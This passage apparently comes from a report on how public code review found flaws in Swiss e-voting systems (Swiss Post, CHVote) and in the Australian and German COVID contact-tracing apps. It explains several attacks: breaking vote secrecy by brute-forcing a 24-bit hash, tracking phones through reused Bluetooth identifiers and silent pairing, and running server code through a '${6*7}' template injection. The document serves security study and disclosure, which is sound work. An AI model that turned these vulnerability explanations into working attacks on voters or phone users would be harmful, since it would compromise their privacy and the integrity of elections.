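Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 22 September 2023* (2023) covers 19 reports from the summer of 2023. The company had accepted eight, rejected four and not yet finished reviewing seven. It rated seven of the accepted reports low severity and one high. Florian Moser found the high-severity flaw, a failure to isolate commands running at the same time from one another.

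Ben Smyth submitted four of the low-severity reports. Two suggested stricter definitions for the mathematical proofs. Another described a flaw much like the incomplete hash of 2019, again in the voting client's zero-knowledge proofs. This time a later check would have stopped the altered vote, but Swiss Post added the missing data to the hash anyway. The recurrence is a little surprising, given the attention this kind of mistake received in 2019.

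The security researcher Ruben Santamarta reviewed the code periodically for two years as part of the programme. He wrote in the third part of Reversemode's *Finding vulnerabilities in Swiss Post's e-voting system*, in January 2024, that the code had been "kind of a mess" from a security perspective when he started but that many areas had since improved dramatically. He also described three more flaws, which Swiss Post planned to address in its next version.

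One of these concerned the public numbers on which the encryption depends. As in the 2019 repair of the trapdoor, the software calculates them from a public text, called a seed, which is supposed to be the name of the election. Santamarta found that the software checked whether the numbers matched the seed, but not whether the seed matched the name of the election. An administrator could therefore have used a different text, and could have made the extra characters hard for colleagues to notice in the file by putting them after many spaces and blank lines.

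Santamarta did not find a practical attack based on this. The software hashes the seed, so an administrator who chooses the seed still cannot choose the resulting numbers. It also tests that the relevant numbers are prime. Swiss Post asked Gaudry, one of the Nancy researchers, for a second opinion, and he concluded that even a freely chosen seed would not help an attacker break the encryption.

The other two flaws involved write-in votes, where voters type a name themselves. One was that the counting software cut off entries longer than 500 characters, but the separate verification software did not. Malicious voters might have used this mismatch to make a correct count look corrupt if the encryption had not limited entries to 430 characters. The other flaw was that the software did not validate write-ins properly.

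None of these reports counted as critical, and according to Netzwoche, Swiss Post said in July 2026 that nobody had ever found a critical flaw through the programme. That result depends partly on how "critical" is defined, which Swiss Post itself decides with YesWeHack. The attack on vote secrecy apparently did not qualify as critical, even though it broke one of the system's main legal guarantees.

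### The intrusion tests of 2025 and 2026

The latest public intrusion test ran from 6 to 24 July 2026. In *Hacker test passed*, Dauner (2026) reports that Swiss Post received 85 reports and confirmed six findings, for which it paid about 38,000 francs. One finding was high severity, one was medium and four were low. The high-severity flaw could have affected the availability of the voting server, but not the security of votes already cast. In 2025, Swiss Post confirmed only one finding, which did not affect security, and paid 500 francs for it.

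Swiss Post says that participation was much higher in 2026, citing 5,479 IP addresses from 107 countries that accessed the test system, compared with 2,600 from 54 countries the year before. But the number of IP addresses is a poor guide to the number of reviewers. One person may use several addresses by switching from home broadband to a phone, a whole university department may share one, and some addresses may belong to automated programs that scan the internet. The count also includes people who opened the page out of curiosity alongside those who spent weeks attacking the system, and it leaves out anyone who reviewed the source code without visiting the test system.

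The cause of the rise from one finding to six is also unclear. In 2026, Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers expanded access and offered an extra €3,000 for each of the first three confirmed findings. The extra findings might have come from these testers, from the larger crowd, or from changes in the software. If they came from the 20 testers, the lesson would be about giving a few skilled people better access.

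Stéphane Adamiste of the security company Orange Cyberdefense completed the commissioned examination in January 2026. Its only finding was that the cantons had reviewed their lists of risks after a new software release but had not updated them to reflect its improvements. Adamiste examined the cantons' procedures, so this result does not measure paid experts' ability to review code.

| Channel | Finder | Finding | Severity or reward |
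|---|---|---|---|
| Early bug bounty, 2021 | Cortier and colleagues | Insiders could learn how chosen voters had voted | €40,000 |
| Bug bounty, 2023 | Florian Moser | Commands running at the same time were not isolated | High |
| Bug bounty, 2023 | Ben Smyth | Incomplete hash, imprecise definitions, unclear instructions for voters | Low |
| Bug bounty, to January 2024 | Ruben Santamarta | Unchecked seed, faulty handling of write-ins | No practical attack through the seed |
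| Intrusion test, 2025 | Not named | One finding | 500 francs |
| Intrusion test, 2026 | Not named | Six findings | One high, one medium, four low |
| Commissioned examination of cantons, 2026 | Adamiste | Risk assessments not updated | Potential improvement |

As in 2019, the people who read the specification or the code found the problems with secrecy and the mathematical checks. Someone attacking the voting website would have been unlikely to notice the unchecked seed, for instance, because only an administrator supplies it.

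### CHVote

Swiss Post's system is the only one that Swiss voters currently use. The canton of Geneva began developing a rival design, CHVote, in 2016 and stopped funding it in 2018. Work on it continued, and the Federal Chancellery provided new money in 2024. In 2025, the same three researchers from Nancy, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, published a systematic review of CHVote, *Breaking verifiability and vote privacy in CHVote*, which reported nine attacks or variants of attacks. Two relied on a bug in the reference implementation, the program that shows how to put the design into practice. The design itself made the rest possible.

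The specification had been available since 2017, so experts could study the design for about eight years before anyone published these attacks. The design kept changing, with 20 versions of the specification by 2024, so some of the flaws may have been newer. Other researchers had found an attack on the design in 2017, which the designers fixed, and the Nancy team knew of no others after that. The public reference code had reached version 2.3.1 by December 2024, but it is less clear when outsiders could first read it.

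CHVote, like Swiss Post's system, sends each voter a sheet with a code for every candidate. Four authorities each contribute a part of every code. Suppose a dishonest authority wants to know whether Alice voted for Anna. It changes its part of the code for Anna after the sheets have gone out. If Alice votes for Anna, she sees the wrong code, stops and complains. If she votes for Bruno, she sees the right code and carries on, so the authority learns that she did not choose Anna.

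This would normally leave a trace, because at the end Alice also checks a participation code that depends on the parts for all the candidates. Each authority's contribution to this code is a short hash of its parts,

H(M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ)

where M₁ is its part of the code for Anna. The hash is at most 24 bits long, so it has only about 16.8 million possible values. The dishonest authority can keep trying different replacements for M₁ until it finds one that gives the same hash as before. This takes about 17 million attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. When Alice votes for Bruno, her participation code is then correct, and neither she nor the honest authorities notice anything.

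Another attack changes votes. The authorities answer the voter's device independently and never compare what they have received. If the device and one authority are both dishonest, they can register a vote for Bruno while Alice sees the correct code for Anna. An auditor would notice after the count that the authorities' records disagree, but could not tell which were right. Swiss Post's software now includes a "dispute resolver", a program that looks for such disagreements between the software's components and settles them before the count. Adamiste lists it among the changes in release 1.5.

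The bug in the reference code had a similar effect. The program omitted some of the checks that the specification required of the authorities, so the first authority could replace the ballots it received with any votes it liked. Again, only the auditor would find out, after the count. Formal proofs had missed the problems with verifiability because they relied on the assumption that the counted ballots were the ones the honest authority had recorded, and in practice nobody can tell which authority is honest.

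CHVote suggests that a thorough review can come long after code is published. One plausible reason is that nobody was using the system in real elections, so researchers had less to gain from studying it. Few people also seem able to do this work, since the same team found the secrecy flaws in both of Switzerland's main systems.

### Basel-Stadt on 8 March 2026

On Friday 6 March 2026, two days before a national vote, the State Chancellery of Basel-Stadt announced that it would probably be unable to count the canton's electronic votes. The canton offered internet voting to about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities. Of these, 2,048 voted online, and the canton could not decrypt any of their votes. Swissinfo reported in *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) that staff needed USB sticks to open the electronic ballot box and that all the keys to it failed.

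The missing votes did not affect the national results, which were clear, and the ballot had no cantonal questions, but the people who cast them still had their votes go uncounted. One former Basel politician protested outside the city hall that the canton had told voters too late for them to vote another way.

It is still unclear what was wrong with the sticks. A member of the canton's parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, pointed out in a question to the cantonal government that accounts differed on whether the problem had affected one stick or several. The member also asked whether there was a backup, and whether other cantons relied on external hardware in the same way or had just been lucky.

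The State Chancellery stressed that the incident had no connection to Swiss Post's system. In Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, the political scientist Michael Hermann disagreed, arguing that a secure system should make such human errors impossible. The Chancellery may be right that the software had no fault, but the system is designed to keep part of the key off Swiss Post's servers so that they cannot open the ballot box alone. If the sticks held that part, the encryption was working as intended when it also prevented the canton from opening the ballot box.

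The canton had published its procedures for handling this equipment. A 2023 version from the Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt, the State Chancellery, called for PIN-protected USB sticks with built-in encryption wherever staff had to store particularly sensitive data. Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025), updated three months before the vote, set out who was responsible for buying the computers, installing the software and storing the hardware. Anybody could read these documents, but nobody could tell from them whether the sticks would work in March.

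Source code has the same limitation. A reviewer can establish what the program will do if it receives the right key, but not whether the keyholder will be able to supply it. The bug bounty offered up to €40,000 for a software flaw that made a single vote impossible to decrypt, yet more than two thousand votes became unreadable and no one had identified such a flaw. The intrusion test would not have helped either, because it takes place on a copy of the system. In August 2026, Swiss Post accurately reported that the digital ballot box had withstood every attack, although Basel-Stadt had been unable to open a real ballot box five months earlier.

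### What the January audit had covered

Adamiste completed his examination of Basel-Stadt and three other cantons on 9 January 2026, two months before the failure. The Federal Chancellery had commissioned it because of Swiss Post's release 1.5, and he chose 27 requirements that the new software might affect. Several dealt with the handling of keys and other critical data. Under one of them, nobody may access a data carrier containing such data without another person knowing.

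Key handling was therefore in scope, but for each requirement Adamiste asked only whether release 1.5 had changed anything. He did not reassess whether the cantons met the requirements as a whole. He concluded that the new dispute resolver made no difference to compliance with the rules on data carriers, because the canton would install it on an existing computer under existing procedures. He worked from documents and statements, and assumed that the security measures they described were in place and effective. He did not observe any of these measures in practice, so an audit like this could not have discovered a faulty USB stick.

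A broader audit in May 2025 was meant to reassess the cantons' infrastructure and organisational measures in full. It was published under the same title as the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. A proper check of key handling would have fitted better in that audit, though a stick that worked in May might have failed by the following March.

A rehearsal shortly before the vote, with the same sticks and PINs, would probably have been a better test than any document review. Basel-Stadt's procedures already provided for test votes, so it matters whether staff used the real equipment for them. A rehearsal would have been less useful if someone had tampered with the sticks afterwards, and the authorities have not ruled out wrongdoing. In March, the public prosecutor's office said its digital crime specialists had found signs that raised an initial suspicion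 of electoral fraud. An external investigation also began, and the canton suspended its internet voting trial until 31 December 2026.

Neither investigation appears to have published its conclusions by the end of November. The trial was still suspended on 30 November, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). In March, the cantonal government accepted that the failure had violated the political rights of a voter living in Alsace. She also wanted the government to address whether the State Chancellery had breached its duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because the government had already granted her original request. Other cantons are expanding their trials. Neuchâtel offered internet voting on 29 November for the first time since 2019, and Graubünden plans to extend it to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February 2027.

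## Australia's COVIDSafe app

Australia released its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020 and published its source code 12 days later. By then, outsiders had found the app's most serious privacy flaws by reverse-engineering the released version. In Switzerland, researchers could read a published specification and source code from the start. COVIDSafe is therefore a better case for studying what published code adds when skilled people are willing to work without it.

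### How the app worked

The government tied the app to the end of lockdown. Selby (2021) recounts in *The Efficacy, Equity and Externalities of Australia’s COVIDSafe App* that Prime Minister Scott Morrison told Australians to "slip, slop and slap on the app", borrowing from a well-known sunscreen campaign. COVIDSafe's developers started from the code of Singapore's TraceTogether app.

Each phone broadcast a temporary identifier over Bluetooth, which was an encrypted version of the user's ID. The phone downloaded this identifier from a central server and was supposed to replace it every two hours. According to the Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), the app kept records of nearby phones for 21 days. Users who tested positive could agree to upload these records to a national data store. The server then picked out people who had been within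 1.5 metres of the user for at least 15 minutes, and health officials phoned them.

The temporary identifiers had to change often. Otherwise, anyone with a few cheap Bluetooth receivers could recognise a phone in different places and track its owner's movements.

### The first weeks

On the evening of the launch, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley decompiled the Android app, turning the binary back into something close to readable source code. In *COVIDSafe*, Huntley (2021) says he posted the result online "without consideration of legalities" because none of the experts talking to the press had looked inside the app. Another developer, Matthew Robbins, analyzed it the same night. Gizmodo Australia reported that these first analyses confirmed much of what the government had said about the app. But Vanessa Teague, one of the researchers behind the Swiss trapdoor finding, pointed out that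 phones sent their exact model name unencrypted and that the privacy policy did not mention this.

At 1:19 the next morning, the health department received a report of a more serious flaw, which let outsiders follow Android phones for days. Jim Mussared, the developer who found it, had started looking at the app because he wanted to explain to his friends "why they should install" it, he told The New Daily (*Coronavirus app tracking problems identified with Android*, 2020). Later on 27 April, Teague and three colleagues described a similar problem on iPhones.

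The first update came on 5 May. Huntley's group decompiled it, compared it with the previous version and found only cosmetic changes. On the same day, Mussared and Alwen Tiu of the Australian National University reported that attackers could secretly pair their own devices with Android phones running the app. The government published the app's source code on 8 May, and on 14 May it released an update that fixed the flaw found on the first night.

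| Flaw | When outsiders reported it | How they found it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model sent unencrypted | 26 April, before publication | Analysis of the released app | Still open on 25 May |
| Old identifier stored and reused on Android | 27 April, before publication | Decompiled app | 14 May |
| Random part of the Android broadcast not renewed | Apparently before publication | Apparently reverse engineering | 14 May |
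| Old identifiers reused on iPhones | Symptom on 27 April, cause on 21 May | Symptom from the released app, cause possibly from published code | Probably 19 June |
| Silent pairing on Android | 5 May, before publication | Analysis of the released app's Bluetooth connections | Probably 26 May |
| Permanent address exposed through older Bluetooth | Public record on 9 September, after publication | Unclear, but the record cites published code | After version 1.0.21 |

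Some of the fix dates are inferences from version numbers and the health department's brief list of updates. The list's entry for 14 May, for example, mentions only push notifications, although that update also fixed two tracking flaws.

### How a stored identifier let someone follow a phone

When two phones running the app met, one asked for the other's temporary identifier and then sent its own in return. The Android app stored a copy of the identifier it had given out, filed under the Bluetooth address of the device that had asked. It deleted the copy once the exchange was complete. The mistake was that, short of a restart, it deleted the copy at no other time. Suppose a stalker wanted to follow Alice:

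1. The stalker leaves a small device near her office. The device has a fixed Bluetooth address and asks her phone for its identifier.
2. Alice's app sends its current identifier, T₁, and stores a copy under the device's address.
3. The device breaks off without sending anything back, so the app keeps the copy.
4. Two hours later the app switches to a new identifier, T₂, and gives that to other phones. When the stalker's device asks again, however, the app finds the stored copy and sends T₁.
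5. The stalker puts more devices with the same address near Alice's gym and her home. Each of them receives T₁ whenever she passes, until she restarts the app or her phone.

The stalker could not decrypt T₁ to read Alice's ID, but did not need to, because the stalker had first picked up T₁ at her desk and so knew it was hers. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2020-12857, and INCIBE's *CVE-2020-12857* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10.

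The risk to most people was small. Gray and Winterford explained in *Australia’s COVID-19 app is buggy, not yet operational* that an attacker had to get a device within 10 to 20 metres of the target at least once. They and Mussared still recommended the app, except to people for whom being followed for several days could be a major threat.

The repair was easy. Singapore's developers had made the same mistake in the code they shared with Australia, and they fixed it within 19 hours of receiving a report, while Australia took 17 days.

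### How silent pairing exposed permanent identifiers

Every phone has a permanent Bluetooth address, which modern phones normally hide behind temporary ones. But the owner's headphones still have to recognise the phone. When two devices pair, they therefore exchange their permanent addresses and a secret number called an Identity Resolving Key (IRK). The phone can then build each temporary address from two halves,

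r and f(IRK, r)

where r is a random number and f is a function based on encryption. To a stranger, both halves look random. A device that knows the key can take r from any address it hears, calculate f(IRK, r) and check whether the result matches the second half. If it does, the address almost certainly belongs to that phone.

COVIDSafe constantly searched for other devices running the app and accepted any device that identified itself as one. An attacker's device could do so, wait for the phone to connect, and then get the phone to pair with it. Mussared and Tiu (2020) found that on Android this pairing happened without alerting the user. During pairing, the phone sent its permanent Bluetooth address and its Identity Resolving Key (IRK), and the attacker could use either to recognise the phone from then on.

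This flaw, CVE-2020-12856, was worse than the stored identifier because restarting the phone did not help. Uninstalling COVIDSafe did not help either, because the address and key belonged to the phone. An update could prevent new pairings but could not erase what an attacker had already collected. Huntley adds that while the app was installed, the attacker's device could also pose as a keyboard or headset to control the phone or listen through its microphone. He gives the official severity score as 9.8 out of 10.

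Mussared and Tiu kept the details private while they contacted other governments whose apps had a similar design, including Singapore's and Alberta's. The health department's list records a "Bluetooth security and malicious beacon fix" on 26 May, three weeks after their report.

It is hard to know whether anyone exploited these flaws. The Department of Health notes that the privacy regulator received no complaints and no reports of data breaches between May and November 2020. But people whose phones had silently paired with a stranger's device would not have known to complain.

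### A later flaw, with line numbers

A third Android flaw, CVE-2020-14292, also exposed the phone's permanent address. Contact-tracing apps use low-energy Bluetooth, and the temporary addresses protect only low-energy connections. COVIDSafe did not require this form, so an attacker could trick the app into connecting over an older form of Bluetooth, known as BR/EDR, which revealed the permanent address. NVD's *CVE-2020-14292* (2020), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions up to 1.0.21.

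The original record, MITRE's *CVE-2020-14292*, links to seven lines of the code that the Australian government had published, so anyone who doubted the finding could see the mistake for themselves. Of all the flaws in COVIDSafe, this one is the most clearly connected to the code's publication.

The link does not prove that somebody found the flaw by reading those lines. The record also links to Tiu's page about the flaw, and Tiu had already found the silent pairing without the official source code. Decompiling the app might have exposed this flaw too, because an Android app has to keep the names of the phone functions it calls, including those that open Bluetooth connections.

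### What the private review had covered

Several groups examined COVIDSafe before its launch. The Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA publicly releases COVIDSafe application source code* (2020) lists government security agencies, academics and industry specialists among those who reviewed the source code. The agency developed the app with the health department.

The best-known reviewer was the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre. Its chief executive, Rachael Falk, led a team of independent assessors who spent a week advising the government on bugs, according to 4BC's *Cybersecurity experts debunk COVIDSafe app surveillance claims*. Falk told 4BC that the app "can't track your location". She was right that the app did not collect location data, but other people could use its Bluetooth signals to track the phone.

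Falk's assurance may have been narrower than it sounded. In The Canberra Times' *Decision to launch tracing app without testing criticised*, she said the centre was satisfied with the app's security and privacy features, given the limited personal data it collected and its "intended operation". The tracking flaws arose because the app did not operate as intended. A reviewer could check what data the app was meant to collect and protect, and how, without noticing that it kept sending an expired identifier.

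Still, people with access to the source code had missed flaws that outsiders without it began finding within hours of the launch. A week was probably too short, and some of the outsiders had unusually relevant skills. Mussared, for example, developed Bluetooth products for a living. If the government had hired him for that week, it might have had his report before the launch.

### Obstacles to reporting and reading

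COVIDSafe had no formal programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Huntley says his group tried contacting the health department, the Digital Transformation Agency and the government's cybersecurity hotline, and that the agency phoned only after the group had gone to ABC radio. When the agency published the code, it provided a general support address for feedback and warned that it might not reply to everyone. The agency now has a *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, in which it promises to respond within five business days and asks researchers to keep flaws confidential until it has dealt with them.

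People who wanted to read the published code had to accept the Digital Transformation Agency's terms. They could use it only to obtain information about the app, and they had to report any vulnerability promptly, cover the costs of any third-party claims arising from their access, and stop reading the code if the agency asked. Unlike Swiss Post's 2019 agreement, these terms set no waiting period before researchers could publish a flaw. But the possibility of being told to stop in the middle of an investigation might alone have put people off. Sadler reports in *COVIDSafe code released, but developers unhappy* that Huntley said the licence inhibited engineers in his group from looking at the code.

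Australia invited people to look for bugs, but the agency did not let them submit fixes directly. It also removed the history of earlier changes. Mussared told Gizmodo Australia that it "might as well have just put a zip file on their website". Raymond's argument for many eyes relied on users who could send back a fix.

These obstacles slowed the repair of flaws more than their discovery. On 25 May, *The COVIDSafe App* (Mussared and McMurtry, 2020) listed seven main issues that were still open. One was the iPhone flaw that Teague and her colleagues had described four weeks earlier, even though outsiders had since found its cause and suggested a fix.

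### The dispute over the server code

The government published only the code that ran on phones. The Digital Transformation Agency withheld the server code and the algorithm that turned encrypted data into information for health officials, citing people's privacy and the integrity of the overall system.

Teague replied in Sadler's *App server code needed for transparency*, "If it isn't broken, they don't need to keep it secret." She argued that outsiders could help fix the server just as they were helping with the Bluetooth bugs. The server also produced the encrypted identifiers that millions of phones were broadcasting. Without its code or a detailed description, outsiders could not tell what those identifiers contained, or whether Australia had used Singapore's encryption method or invented its own.

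Mussared and McMurtry added that this differed from how the government usually handles private data. A tax office, for example, can keep its records in its own data centres, but COVIDSafe sent encrypted data out by radio and stored it on strangers' phones, so weak encryption could have exposed it to anyone nearby. They also cited cases where researchers had analysed source code and found Australian state governments using insecure cryptography.

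The researchers had the stronger argument. Publishing code need not reveal the secret keys that protect the data, and well-designed encryption stays secure even when attackers know the method. The agency could reasonably have worried that attackers would find a flaw in the server before it could fix the flaw, but it had accepted the same risk with the app. It did publish a specification of the cryptography on 7 September, more than four months after the launch (Teague, 2020, *Privacy-preserving contact tracing probably isn't*).

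Even if the server code had been published, researchers would have had to trust that the server was running it. Build verification requires a copy of the running program, which researchers have for a phone app but not for a government server. This mattered for privacy because phones recorded and uploaded every encounter, however brief, and the promise that officials would see only the close contacts depended on the server.

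### Whether the app worked

A secure contact-tracing app can still fail to detect contacts. At launch, two iPhones running COVIDSafe in the background did not exchange identifiers. In June, the software engineer Richard Nelson found that locked iPhones had stopped creating new temporary identifiers, according to CoinDesk's *From Australia to Norway, contact tracing is struggling to meet expectations*. Users also reported that the app interfered with other Bluetooth devices, including glucose monitors for people with diabetes.

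Some of these failures accidentally protected privacy. Teague (2021), in *Not as Private as We Had Hoped*, noted that an app that isn't running collects no data, and that ordinary users had no way to notice such a failure. A driver notices when a navigation app stops working, but a COVIDSafe user who heard nothing might have had no risky contacts or might have had a broken app.

COVIDSafe had about 7.4 million registrations by 15 May 2021. The Department of Health reports that 779 users who tested positive had uploaded their data, which revealed 2,827 potential close contacts. Contact tracers had already identified many of these people by interviewing patients, so the contact count is a poor measure of what the app added.

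New South Wales used the app to identify 81 close contacts, 17 of whom manual tracing had missed. The app's data also showed that an infected person had visited a club on a date tracers did not know about. This led them to another 544 contacts, two of whom had COVID-19.

The department attributes the low numbers mainly to Australia's success in suppressing the virus, which left little need for the app. This explanation fits Victoria less well than some other states, because Victoria had a large outbreak in mid-2020, the kind of situation the app was for. More than 1,800 infected people there said they had the app, and 649 uploaded their data, but a parliamentary inquiry called its effect on contact tracing "insignificant".

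### What the published code added

Publishing the app's code did not lead to the discovery of the two worst tracking flaws. Jessica Glenn, a developer who had helped to analyse the app, told Sadler that the official code matched what researchers had already learned from reverse engineering. She found this reassuring and had seen no malicious code or deliberate overreach, but the researchers had reached much the same view without the government's help. They also had Singapore's published source code to work from.

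The official code was probably more useful for understanding bugs than for discovering them. Outsiders had seen the symptom of the iPhone flaw in April, and its cause became known 13 days after the code was published. Teague said in September that some updates had introduced new bugs, including ones that stopped the app working in certain situations, and that these were gradually being fixed "after discoveries by Australians examining the code". It is unclear how many of those discoveries came from the official code rather than from decompiled versions or tests on phones.

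Damith Ranasinghe, who worked on a comparison of Android tracing apps, called COVIDSafe "currently well designed" in the University of Adelaide's *Australia’s COVIDSafe app among safest in the world* (2020), and credited developers across the country with continually improving its security. Only a few people did most of this work. In her 2021 talk, Teague named 13 people, including herself, who had found problems in the app, which millions had installed.

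The agency later made better use of outside reviewers. On 30 November 2020, it published the code for a major update to the app's Bluetooth system and asked for comments before releasing the update on 19 December. Four days later, a patch fixed a problem that the technical community had identified. Outsiders had either missed this problem during the 19 days of consultation or reported it too late for the release. Another security update followed in February.

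Even then, reading the source could not replace examining the app itself. Huntley complained in May that without a history of changes, nobody could tell from the published code when the agency had fixed a bug. His group had decompiled and compared the versions from before and after the first update, and found that the update fixed none of the privacy flaws.

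## Germany's Corona-Warn-App and surveys of other tracing apps

Germany developed its contact-tracing app, Corona-Warn-App, in public, including the server code. Australia withheld the equivalent code for its app, COVIDSafe. In October 2020 a researcher found a flaw in the German server code that could have let strangers run their own commands on the server. Without the source code, outsiders would probably have had to attack a live government system to find it. The researcher was searching many projects for one kind of mistake rather than reviewing this app in particular.

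### Building the app in public

The German government commissioned the software company SAP and the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom to develop the app. The first public documents appeared on 13 May 2020 and the first code in the following days, according to an interview that hansamann posted on SAP's community site. The BSI, Germany's federal cyber security agency, says the app reached the app stores on 16 June.

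Anyone could follow the Corona-Warn-App's development on the code-sharing website GitHub and raise problems there as public "issues", but the project asked people to report security flaws privately through SAP.

The number of outsiders who took part is unclear. Deutsche Telekom's *Programmed in less than 50 Days* reports more than 109,000 visitors to the code and about 7,250 "contributions" before the launch. SAP instead describes the 7,250 as community and project members who participated. Deutsche Telekom's version seems more likely, since one busy developer can make hundreds of contributions. Both versions include the paid team as well as volunteers.

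### The part that belonged to Apple and Google

The app relied on exposure notification software that Apple and Google built into their phone operating systems. Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to produce the identifiers it broadcast over Bluetooth. Other phones stored the identifiers they received for 14 days. Users who tested positive could upload their recent daily keys to the server. Everyone else's phone then downloaded those keys, recalculated the identifiers and looked for matches. COVIDSafe, by contrast, did the matching on a government server.

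Apple and Google's framework handled the cryptography, Bluetooth signals and risk calculation. *Checking Contact Tracing App Implementations*, by Flood, Chan and colleagues, describes the apps built on it as essentially wrappers. Someone reading the German code could check when the app requested a user's keys and where it sent them, but not how the phone recorded an encounter. Flood and colleagues did not check this either, and assumed that the framework had no problems.

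This also made failures hard to trace. For *Public Perception of the German COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App Corona-Warn-App*, Beierle, Dhakal and colleagues (2021) collected all 78,963 reviews of the app up to early February 2021. The most common words pointed to technical problems, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the app, Apple and Google's software, the phone's settings or a misunderstanding.

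### What the security agency tested

The BSI also had the app tested by specialists with full access. *CWA and CovPass* (2022), by Jeschke of the BSI and Heinze of the security company ERNW, describes two years of this work. Every two weeks, testers spent five to seven days attacking a dedicated copy of the system and reviewing its source code. A typical round covered two mobile apps, three web interfaces and nine back-end systems. The work produced about 80 reports, including those on CovPass, Germany's COVID certificate app.

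In each round, the testers compared the new source code with the previous version and focused on the changes. This saved time, but Jeschke and Heinze warned that such a comparison gives little context. A tester may not see that a change is harmful without tracing where its data comes from.

The testers found that the iPhone app inserted text from the server directly into a database command, so a malicious server could have altered the command. The developers fixed this before releasing that version and documented it publicly on GitHub. The testers also found that an uploaded error log could run a script in the browser of the developer who opened it. The first repair stopped the script but still let the uploader tamper with the page, so the developers eventually stopped displaying the file's name.

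Components from other suppliers were not explicitly in scope, but the testers still found several flaws in them, including some that let an attacker run code remotely. The BSI reported the flaws to the suppliers.

### The error message that could run code

The October 2020 flaw was in the part of the server that received keys from people who had tested positive. An upload could also name the countries the person had visited. The server compared each name with a list of supported countries and put any unmatched name into an error message.

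The Java function that built this message treated the text as a template. In such a template, anything between `${` and `}` is an expression for the computer to evaluate. A harmless example shows the problem:

1. Someone sends an upload that gives `${6*7}` as a visited country.
2. The server finds no such country on its list and copies the text into the error message.
3. The function evaluates the expression, and the message now complains about a country called 42.

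Someone who can make the server multiply two numbers this way can also make it run Java code or system commands. The check on the country of origin had the same fault.

Only people with a positive test were supposed to upload keys. They received a one-time code, called a TAN, which a separate server verified. But the main server checked the countries before the TAN, so an attacker could use the flaw without a valid TAN. GitHub's *Securing the fight against COVID-19 through open source* points out that checking the TAN first would not have been enough, because anyone with a positive test could still have used the flaw.

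Alvaro Muñoz of GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in open-source software, confirmed the problem on a private copy of the server. The attack made the server send out its configuration data, including its database credentials. Muñoz did not try this on the live system, which may have had other protections. The database did not record who had submitted the keys, so a mass theft of medical records was unlikely. But an attacker with access to the database might have been able to delete keys or add fake ones, causing people to miss warnings or receive false ones.

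Muñoz reported the flaw on 21 October, according to the advisory from GitHub Security Lab. SAP acknowledged the report the next day and corrected the public code on 23 October. The corrected version went live on 27 October. SAP asked GitHub to keep the flaw confidential while the BSI tested the fix. On 1 November the developers merged a stronger repair, which stopped the server from evaluating expressions in these messages at all. The BSI had confirmed the fix by 9 November.

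This was fast, although a server is easier to update than millions of phones. Working in public also created a risk, because for four days anyone could compare the old and new code on GitHub and see what had been wrong while the live server was presumably still running the old version. GitHub's account mentions no attack during that time.

### How long the flaw had been public

GitHub did not say in either of its accounts when the faulty code entered the project. The only clue to the date is that Belgium had copied the German server code for its own app before the flaw appeared, so the flaw was not in the earliest versions. Because the project published its first code in mid-May, the flaw had been public for at most a little over five months, and probably for less.

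Not knowing when the faulty lines were added limits what the case can show. If they were a week old, outside reviewers found them very quickly. If they had been there since the summer, thousands of visitors had failed to notice or report them, and several rounds of official testing might have missed them too. It is also unclear whether the BSI's testers had examined those lines before October.

### One query, many projects

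In GitHub's *Bean Stalking*, Muñoz describes starting with a 2018 flaw in another program, Nexus Repository Manager, and then looking for variants of it elsewhere. The team wrote a query for CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, to find code in which user input reaches an error-message template. They ran it on many open-source projects and found several serious flaws. Corona-Warn-App appeared in a later batch of results.

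Here one small team searched many programs for a single mistake, rather than many people examining one program as Raymond had pictured. Because the German code was public, GitHub could scan it without anybody at SAP having to ask. The number of people who had already viewed the code did not affect whether the query would find the flaw.

A human expert still had to understand the original flaw, turn it into a query, recognise that one of the results was serious and prove that an attack worked. The query could find only the pattern it described. It would not have detected that COVIDSafe kept sending an expired identifier, for example, because that mistake did not involve error messages.

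Jamie Cool, a GitHub vice president, told Threatpost that the discovery was an example of "open source saving the day". GitHub had an interest in saying so, since it hosts open-source projects and promotes the scanning tool that found the flaw. But the claim is largely right in this case, because researchers had no binary to decompile, whereas they had one for COVIDSafe's app. SAP or the BSI could have run a similar query on private code, but apparently neither had.

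Publishing code does not guarantee that someone will run the right check in time. Health departments in Germany also used SORMAS, a contact-tracing program whose code had been public since 2016. Heise's *Security Flaws discovered in the Pandemic Management System SORMAS* reported that attackers could have accessed the system until shortly before the article appeared.

### Studies of many apps

Several research teams examined many tracing apps at once. In the largest of these studies, *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a tool called COVIDGuardian and used it on 40 Android apps. They decompiled the apps from their binaries, so they did not need the source code.

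COVIDGuardian looks for personal data in an app and follows it through the program. If the app has a box labelled "Full name", the tool matches the word "name" and marks the variable that holds what the user types. It then checks whether the contents of that variable reach a place other programs might read, such as a log. It also checks for common security weaknesses and sends each app to a set of virus scanners.

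Of the 40 apps, 29 used at least one outdated or risky cryptographic method, and 22 stored sensitive information as plain text. About three-quarters contained a tracker, such as Google's or Facebook's analytics software. Only one, from Kyrgyzstan, contained malware.

These numbers do not show that attackers could break into 29 apps. Malaysia's app, for instance, used the outdated method to help confirm that a connection was valid, and the study did not show that anyone could exploit this. When the researchers checked COVIDGuardian's 315 findings by hand, about 96 per cent were correct, compared with 47 per cent for MobSF, a popular scanner. This check measured false alarms but did not count missed flaws. COVIDGuardian looks for general weaknesses, so it could easily miss a mistake in the contact-tracing logic.

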